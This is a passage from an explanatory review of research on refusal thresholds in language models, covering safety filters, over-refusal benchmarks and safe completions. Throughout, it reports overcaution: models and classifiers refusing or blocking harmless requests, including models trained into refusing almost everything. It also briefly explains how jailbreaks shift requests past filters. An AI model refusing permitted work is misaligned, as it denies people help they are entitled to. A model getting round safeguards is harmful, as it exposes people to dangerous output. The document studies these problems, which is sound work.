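The added filter was Llama Guard 3, which doesn't officially support Arabic. Four of the five fine-tuned models refused fewer harmful prompts with it. A filter that only blocks responses can't lower the refusal rate, so either this one must have changed responses in some other way or the automatic judge failed to classify some of its interventions as refusals.

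Human reviewers also examined 44 responses to harmful prompts that weren't effective refusals. They judged only 25 to be harmful, 9 to be partial or leaky refusals, 6 to be confused or irrelevant, and 4 to be safe redirections.

### Moving the cut-off around a fixed model

Chang and colleagues moved a refusal threshold without retraining the language model. Their filter, RISA, checks the model's first response before deciding whether to intervene:

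1. The model responds, and RISA records whether the response is a refusal.
2. A set of fixed rules looks for clear signs that the request is harmful or harmless. A match gives a harm score of 0.95 or 0.05.
3. If no rule matches, a small classifier called a probe calculates a score from the model's internal state. RISA ignores this score if the state is too different from those in the probe's training data.
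4. If the model answered and the score is at or above the refusal threshold, RISA replaces the answer with a standard refusal.
5. If the model refused and the score is at or below a lower threshold, RISA asks it to respond again, with added safety guidance.

In all other cases, RISA keeps the first response. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues raised the refusal threshold from 0.70 to 0.95 and held the lower threshold at 0.15. The table shows refusal rates at 0.70 and 0.95.

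| Requests | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, Do-Not-Answer | 83% to 73% | 93% to 76% | 93% to 81% |
| Harmful, HarmBench | 90% to 84% | 99% to 96% | 96% to 96% |
| Harmful, XSTest | 93% to 86% | 96% to 86% | 93% to 89% |
| Harmless, OR-Bench | 26% to 25% | 8% to 5% | 54% to 53% |
| Harmless, XSTest | 15% to 14% | 14% to 11% | 15% to 13% |

Raising the threshold reduced over-refusal by only 1 to 3 percentage points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by as much as 17 points. This is partly because most of the unnecessary refusals came from the models themselves. Without RISA, Qwen3-4B refused 55% of the harmless OR-Bench requests. A higher threshold makes RISA add fewer refusals, but it can't remove refusals the model has already learned.

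Llama also lost less safety on Do-Not-Answer than its drop in refusals might suggest. Its refusal rate fell by 17 points, but its rate of harmful answers rose only from 0% to 1%. On HarmBench, its refusal rate fell by 3 points and its rate of harmful answers rose by the same amount, from 1% to 4%. The effect of a looser threshold on safety therefore depends on how the model responds to the requests it no longer refuses.

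### Adding a refusal is easier than removing one

RISA can always replace an answer with a refusal, but it can't force a model to answer. In the main experiment, it prompted Qwen3-4B to try again on 84 harmless OR-Bench requests that the model had refused. When Chang and colleagues used only this kind of correction, over-refusal fell from 55% to 45%, or by about 20 of the 200 requests, so most of the second attempts must have been refusals too.

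The main experiment set both thresholds separately for each model. Compared with the models alone, RISA raised refusals of harmful requests by 12 to 44 points and over-refusal on XSTest by 3 to 10 points. On OR-Bench, over-refusal fell for the two Qwen models and rose from 4% to 8% for Llama.

Training the probe on more prompts made it better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, which reduced both kinds of error without a change in the refusal threshold. Chang and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.70 and trained the probe on 119 prompts, then on 1,188. For Qwen3-4B, the share of harmful prompts flagged rose from 90% to 94%, and the share of harmless prompts flagged fell from 24% to 9%. The probes for the other two models also improved on both measures.

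Zbib and colleagues found a similar signal inside their Arabic models. In Qwen 7B, a cut-off on that signal flagged 83.3% of harmful prompts and 6.4% of harmless ones. The original model refused 69.9% of harmful prompts and 8.3% of harmless ones, so its refusals made poor use of information already present in the model.

### Partial answers in place of refusals

A yes-or-no threshold makes mistakes serious, because a request just below it gets a full answer and one just above it gets nothing. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem with safe completions, which are answers that leave out the dangerous details. A model trained this way can answer in full, give only general information, or refuse and suggest an alternative.

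During reinforcement learning, each response earns a reward of

$$r=h\times s$$

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer to a borderline request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, and a general overview scores 0.6 and 1. The overview earns 0.6 and the full answer 0.4, so the model learns to give the overview. A bare refusal would be safe but would earn little, because it is unhelpful.

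The formula doesn't rule out every unsafe answer. If the full answer scored 0.7 for safety, it would receive a higher reward than the overview, even though it would still break the rules slightly. Safe RLHF limits average harm, whereas this reward penalizes each violation according to its severity.

OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one based on refusals and the other on safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The two were about equally safe on other requests, although the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity.

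Its remaining failures were milder. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's safety rules, rated a third fewer of its responses as clearly unsafe than they did for the refusal-trained model. They rated 90% of its responses safe or borderline safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

The difference was larger between two released models. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5 Thinking posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of those from o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence that safe completions make failures milder.

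Developers can also make refusals more useful without moving the threshold. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by adding explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals. This improvement would not show up in an over-refusal rate.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

A model's strictness can depend heavily on the safeguards around it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

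The safeguards rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for potentially harmful requests and responses. When a classifier blocked a request to the original Fable 5, a less capable Claude model answered instead, so a false alarm usually gave the user a weaker answer rather than none. Anthropic reported at the launch that the model itself rarely refused harmless prompts about general usage rules, user wellbeing or bias.

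Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it on newly created data. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic attributes the drop to both a less cautious threshold and a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests.

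The total behind that 85% includes requests that the classifier was right to block, so the 85% is not a drop in the over-refusal rate. The launch figure, that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, also includes correct blocks. If nearly all sessions are harmless, at most about 5% of the harmless ones can have involved a false alarm. But the rate among biologists could be much higher than the average over all sessions.

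Comparing Fable with Mythos gives another measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post based on Anthropic's figures, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. The post attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The gap isn't an over-refusal rate either, because the weaker model that receives the flagged tasks can still complete some of them.

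### Why Anthropic blocks requests that are probably harmless

Anthropic uses a safety margin partly to make its safeguards more robust. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, unlock only a narrow set of behaviours. If the margin is wide enough, a minor jailbreak may give access only to the probably harmless requests within it, not to the dangerous ones beyond.

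Suppose a filter blocks requests with a harm score above 0.5, and a jailbreak lowers every request's score by 0.3. Requests with true scores of up to 0.8 then get through. If the cut-off were 0.2, only requests with true scores of up to 0.5 would get through. As with a robot trained to a tighter limit, this extra margin of 0.3 would not fully protect against a larger shift.

Anthropic widened Fable 5's safeguards after Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. A new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic judged that the original technique had given access only to low-risk defensive work. The company explained why a stricter threshold might be more robust, but it did not show how much difference the threshold makes because it did not compare how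 often jailbreaks succeed at different margins.

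## Do stricter refusers hold up better on unfamiliar requests?

Stricter language models can be safer on topics that their safety training didn't cover, but this is largely because they refuse almost anything that looks risky, including many harmless requests. It is less clear whether strictness helps a model recognise harm in an unfamiliar form, and comparisons between models can't settle this. Most of the studies below measured refusals on fixed sets of requests, so they provide evidence about behaviour. Two also tested requests that differed from the training data in a known way, which provides some evidence about robustness.

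### Two audits that seem to disagree

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open-weight models. Two years earlier, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had reported in *OR-Bench* a correlation of 0.89 between over-refusal and safety across 32 models, and concluded that most of them simply traded over-refusal for safety.

The two studies correlated refusals of harmless requests with different rates. Cui and colleagues used refusals of harmful requests, so a trade-off produces a positive number. Al Hasan and Biswas used unsafe answers to harmful requests, so a trade-off would produce a negative number. One study therefore found a strong trade-off, and the other found almost none.

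Different requests don't explain the gap, because Al Hasan and Biswas's figure of −0.032 follows from the rates they published for the OR-Bench requests, which Cui and colleagues created. Cui and colleagues had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite each one into five borderline versions. They counted a version as harmless if at least two of three other models judged it safe. This produced 80,000 harmless requests, and they added about 600 harmful ones.

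The correlation of 0.89 is based on a hard subset of about 1,000 harmless requests, each of which at least three leading models had refused. Models look much stricter on this subset than on the full set. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused 69.3% of the subset but only 6.8% of the full set. The rank correlation is still about 0.88 for the 20 models with published rates on the full set, so the choice of subset doesn't explain the strong correlation.

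Each study's definition of failure matters more. Cui and colleagues counted every harmful request that a model didn't refuse, even if its answer was safe, and found that Llama-3.1-8B failed on 9.0% of harmful requests. Al Hasan and Biswas counted only unsafe answers and put the same model's failure rate at 0.46%. For Qwen-1.5-7B, the two figures were 15.0% and 4.30%. A model that refuses readily will refuse many harmless requests as well as many harmful ones, so the correlation of 0.89 partly reflects a general readiness to refuse, whether or not the refusals prevent harm.

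The correlation also depends on which models are tested. Cui and colleagues mostly tested models from large developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Al Hasan and Biswas included smaller regional models, some of which did badly on both measures. Leaving out one of these, the Indian model Airavata, changes the correlation from −0.03 to about −0.40. Comparing the models' ranks, as the earlier study did, gives about −0.31 with Airavata included. With so few models, chance could explain either figure, but both are consistent with a weak trade-off.

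For four of the 21 models, the table shows the OR-Bench rates given earlier alongside their rates on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups.

| Model | OR-Bench, over-refusal | OR-Bench, harmful compliance | ToxiGen, over-refusal | ToxiGen, harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 17.08% | 0.05% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 3.32% | 0.01% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.93% | 0.22% |
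| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 50.04% | 4.22% |

Across all 21 models on ToxiGen, those that refused more harmless prompts also tended to give more unsafe answers (correlation about 0.72). A weak model can raise this correlation by misjudging both harmless and harmful prompts.

Unsafe answers are also hard to count consistently. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every response. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. Such errors tend to hide any real relationship between over-refusal and harmful compliance.

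### Why comparing models doesn't isolate strictness

Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B are about the same size, but they differ in training data and safety training as well as in how readily they refuse. Any of these differences could explain why Qwen made fewer mistakes. Even in the study that found a strong trade-off, GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 and GPT-4-turbo each refused 12.7% of the hard harmless requests, but GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 failed to refuse 37.9% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4-turbo failed to refuse 3.5%.

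A better comparison changes the strictness of a single model. Cui and colleagues did this with four models, using a system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads before each request) that told them to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 then refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 55 points more of the hard harmless ones. For Mistral-large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points. The same instruction therefore led to far more mistaken refusals in one model than in the other. This test used the original requests, so it doesn't show whether the added strictness would carry over to new ones.

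The models in both audits are also older than the leading models of late 2026, and many are much smaller. Of the 21 models in the later audit, 17 have 9 billion parameters or fewer. Al Hasan and Biswas found that strictness changed little between generations of the same model family, but they caution that this may not hold for future models.

### Does rewording a request change the answer?

A model that judges intent should treat two wordings of the same request alike. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested this in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* with about 10,000 prompts. They generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless prompts that look risky, for example by changing the tone or softening a keyword. An automatic filter removed paraphrases whose meaning had changed too much.

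For each prompt that a model refused, Anonto and colleagues found the five most similar prompts that it had answered. They scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and those five. The score combines differences in the model's representation of each word, in the probabilities it gave to the words, and in how predictable the whole prompt was to the model. They treat a score of at least 0.75 as severe inconsistency, and the last column of the table shows the share of refusals that reached it.

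| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Refusals with severe inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 47.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% |

The two strictest models were also the least consistent, but among the others, stricter models weren't always less consistent. Qwen 3 8B and Mistral 7B refused almost the same share of prompts, but severe inconsistency was about a hundred times more common in Mistral's refusals. Qwen 3 8B also refused more than twice as often as Qwen 2.5 7B, yet had a lower rate of severe inconsistency.

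The score may make strict models look worse because it rises when a refused prompt differs more from its answered neighbours. Llama 2 13B answered only about 4,000 prompts, so its refused prompts probably had less similar neighbours than those of a model that answered 10,000. The neighbours also didn't have to be paraphrases, and the filter for meaning was loose, so some pairs may have differed in intent. Refusing one prompt and answering the other could be reasonable in those cases.

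A more direct measure is how often a model treats all versions of a request the same way. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) uses 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, with two paraphrases of each. Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 behaved consistently on 87% to 89% of the requests, and GPT-5.2 on 75%. These figures include harmful requests, so an inconsistent response could be either an unnecessary refusal or a failure to refuse a harmful request.

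### Can models predict their own refusals?

Gondil mainly tested whether models can predict their own refusals. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then responded to the same request in a new conversation, with no memory of the prediction.

The study measures accuracy with d′, as in the earlier analysis of refusal thresholds. Here, d′ shows how well a model's predictions separate the requests it later refuses from those it answers. Overall d′ was high, ranging from 2.4 for GPT-5.2 to 3.5 for Sonnet 4, but it fell by 40% to 75% near the refusal boundary, where a model refused some wordings of a request and answered others. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

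| Model | Rarely refused | Sometimes refused | Often refused | Almost always refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.4% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.7% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 98.9% |

Some of this drop comes from the method itself. Most requests had three versions, so the model had usually refused a request near the boundary once or twice out of three times. Guessing the more common response to each of these requests would be right two thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 did about that well, and the Claude models did somewhat better. Gondil acknowledges that variable behaviour is harder to predict.

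With three versions of a request, the refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. This also weakens another finding, that almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, which Gondil takes as a sign that models switch sharply from answering to refusing. Showing how sharp the boundary is would require more paraphrases per request.

The errors show that a model's confidence is unreliable near the boundary. GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence rating to 80% of its wrong predictions. Llama 3.1 405B often predicted a refusal and then answered, so its predicted boundary was stricter than its actual one. These results don't test whether a stricter model would be more predictable, because the four models differ in much more than strictness.

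### Do strict models react to alarming words?

Refusals may be unstable partly because models learn surface cues, such as the word "kill", instead of judging what a person wants. Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a computer program. A model that relies on such cues may also answer a harmful request that contains none of the words it has learned to associate with harm.

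Strictness changes which of these failures is more common. In the earlier example, a filter gives harmless requests a mean score of 0 and harmful requests a mean score of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose alarming words raise the scores of harmless requests by 0.5, and mild wording lowers the scores of harmful requests by 0.5.

| Threshold | Harmless refused, usual wording | Harmless refused, new wording | Harmful missed, usual wording | Harmful missed, new wording |
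|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strict) | 30.9% | 50.0% | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 (lenient) | 6.7% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 50.0% |

The strict filter still misses fewer harmful requests after the change, but it refuses half of the harmless ones. In this example, both filters rely equally on surface cues. Strictness would do more damage if training a model to refuse more often also made it rely more on those cues.

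In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea. They trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which refused very little, to refuse harmful requests. They then removed the harmful intent from those requests and kept the rest of the wording. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They also paraphrased each harmless version three times, with each paraphrase less similar to the original than the last.

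Training balanced refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless versions before training, after training with 20% of the weight on refusing, and after training with all the weight on refusing.

| Harmless version | Before training | 20% weight on refusing | 100% weight on refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
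| Reworded, same details | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

With 20% of the weight on refusing, the model refused less often as requests became less like the training data. This suggests that it had learned to associate harmless details, such as filing cabinets, with refusal. With all the weight on refusing, it refused nearly everything, so specific cues can't explain much of its behaviour.

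In a separate comparison, Xue and colleagues mixed about 22,000 general instructions and answers into the training data, but the model still refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. Maths problems rarely contain alarming words, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of refusing. When the researchers replaced the general examples with only 248 harmless requests based on the wording of the harmful ones, the model refused 1% of the maths problems. It still refused 59% of the hard OR-Bench requests, which look much riskier than maths problems.

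Other studies provide weaker evidence of surface cues:

- **Names of groups.** Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless ToxiGen prompts that mentioned Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts in the set. It was no safer on the harmful prompts about Jewish people, where it gave unsafe answers 0.19% of the time, compared with 0.11% overall. The rates of unsafe answers are too low, and depend too much on the judge, for a firm conclusion.
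- **Language.** Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, plotted models' internal representations of prompts in two dimensions. The prompts that models tended to refuse unnecessarily often lay between the clearly harmless and clearly harmful ones. Models also represented the same content differently in different languages, so a boundary that works in English may not work in Chinese.
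- **Stock phrases in the training data.** *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the refusal in a safety-training response from the explanation that follows it. Formulaic openings made models more sensitive to superficial cues, even when the opening didn't contain an explicit refusal. The wording of the training responses may therefore matter as well as the number of refusals.

There is less evidence that strict models miss harmful requests in new wording. In the experiments by Xue and colleagues, the models that refused harmless requests most often also refused harmful requests and jailbreaks most often. Before further training, Llama 2 failed to refuse 49% of jailbreaks, averaged over three benchmarks, and refused 14% of harmless requests, averaged over five others. These figures were 7% and 57% after training with general examples, and 12% and 22% after training with the matched harmless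 requests. The model trained with general examples therefore refused 5 percentage points more of the jailbreaks than the one trained with matched requests, but also 35 points more of the harmless requests. The test detected refusals by looking for set phrases, so it doesn't show how many of the other responses were harmful.

Airavata is the clearest example of a model that is both too strict with harmless prompts and too lax with harmful ones. It refused half of the harmless ToxiGen prompts and gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of the harmful ones about mental disability, its worst result for any group. Al Hasan and Biswas didn't examine the training data, but they suspect that safety training data covers race and religion better than disability, which would leave a model with few cues for recognising attacks on disabled people.

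### Refusals learned on one topic

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda, using only refusals as training examples. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. They then tested it on three broad sets of harmful requests, mostly about other subjects.

The share of unsafe responses on those sets fell from 26.3% to 0.14%, even though the model had trained only on politics. But it also refused 74% of the 250 XSTest prompts that look dangerous but are harmless, up from 2% before training. Becoming stricter therefore made the model much safer on unfamiliar topics but did little to help it recognise harm.

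Another method, ThinkSafe, had trained the same base model on many kinds of harmful requests. López-Ávila and colleagues report that the resulting model gave unsafe responses about 5.6% of the time on average across the same three benchmarks, while refusing only 1.2% of the XSTest prompts. The two teams may have selected different prompts, so the results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that broader training data can provide much of the safety with far less over-refusal.

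To teach a more precise boundary, López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of requests that share a topic but differ in intent. One request might ask for a neutral summary of a candidate's tax plan, and the other for a message that misleads older voters about it. They added about 5,000 of the harmless requests to the training data, along with the model's own answers.

They tested the result on 1,539 held-out pairs.

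| Training data | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without harmless counterparts | 32.9% | 91.9% | 1.8 | −0.48 |
| With harmless counterparts | 4.2% | 87.7% | 2.9 | 0.29 |

The values of d′ and c follow from the refusal rates. The added requests made the model less strict and much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Loosening the threshold alone would have let through far more harmful requests. If d′ had stayed at 1.8, cutting over-refusal to 4.2% would have reduced refusals of harmful requests to about 54%.

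This is the best evidence here that better discrimination can carry over to new requests, but the new requests were not very different from the training ones. The held-out pairs came from an earlier set of prompts on the same topic, generated by the same method. The researchers hadn't fully checked for near-duplicates between the training and test data. They also used only one topic, one random seed and, for this comparison, one model.

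They also tried to address surface cues more directly by adding almost 12,000 harmless requests that use dangerous-sounding words. This sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest. Compared with using refusals alone, there were fewer unsafe responses to harmful requests according to the paper's main text, but more according to a figure caption.

### How far the parallel with robots holds

Whether a small sensing error pushes a robot into an unsafe region, or a small change in wording turns an answer into a refusal, depends on how sharply the system reacts to small changes in its input. A car can therefore drive close to a speed limit and still be robust, and a strict model like Qwen 3 8B can apparently be more consistent than a lenient one.

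The parallel with a cost limit is weaker, because nobody has shown that the language models in these studies maximise reward under a fixed limit on average harm. Xue and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{refuse}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{answer}}$$

The first loss is large when the model fails to refuse harmful requests, and the second is large when it fails to answer harmless ones. Dividing by 1 − α gives

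$$L_{\text{answer}}+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,L_{\text{refuse}}$$

The fraction works like a fixed Lagrange multiplier that sets the penalty for failing to refuse. It is 0.25 when α is 0.2 and grows without bound as α approaches 1. At α = 1, the model gains nothing from answering, so it loses nothing by refusing every request. But the formula contains no limit on harm, so we can't tell whether the model is at its limit or how much margin it has, and the proof that the best policy uses its whole allowance doesn't apply.

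A refusal threshold also sets no total allowance for harm, and in this respect it is more like a speed limit than a cost limit. A filter judges each request separately, so refusing one harmful request doesn't make it more likely to answer the next. The total harm depends on how many harmful requests the filter receives. If it misses 6.7% of them, it lets through about 7 out of 100 and 67 out of 1,000.

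Safe RLHF, which does limit average harm, is closer to the robot case. A model that reached the best policy under a binding limit would be exactly at that limit, so it might exceed it if users began sending more harmful requests or wording them in ways the cost model hadn't seen. None of the studies discussed here trained such a model at several limits and tested each version on the same unfamiliar requests.
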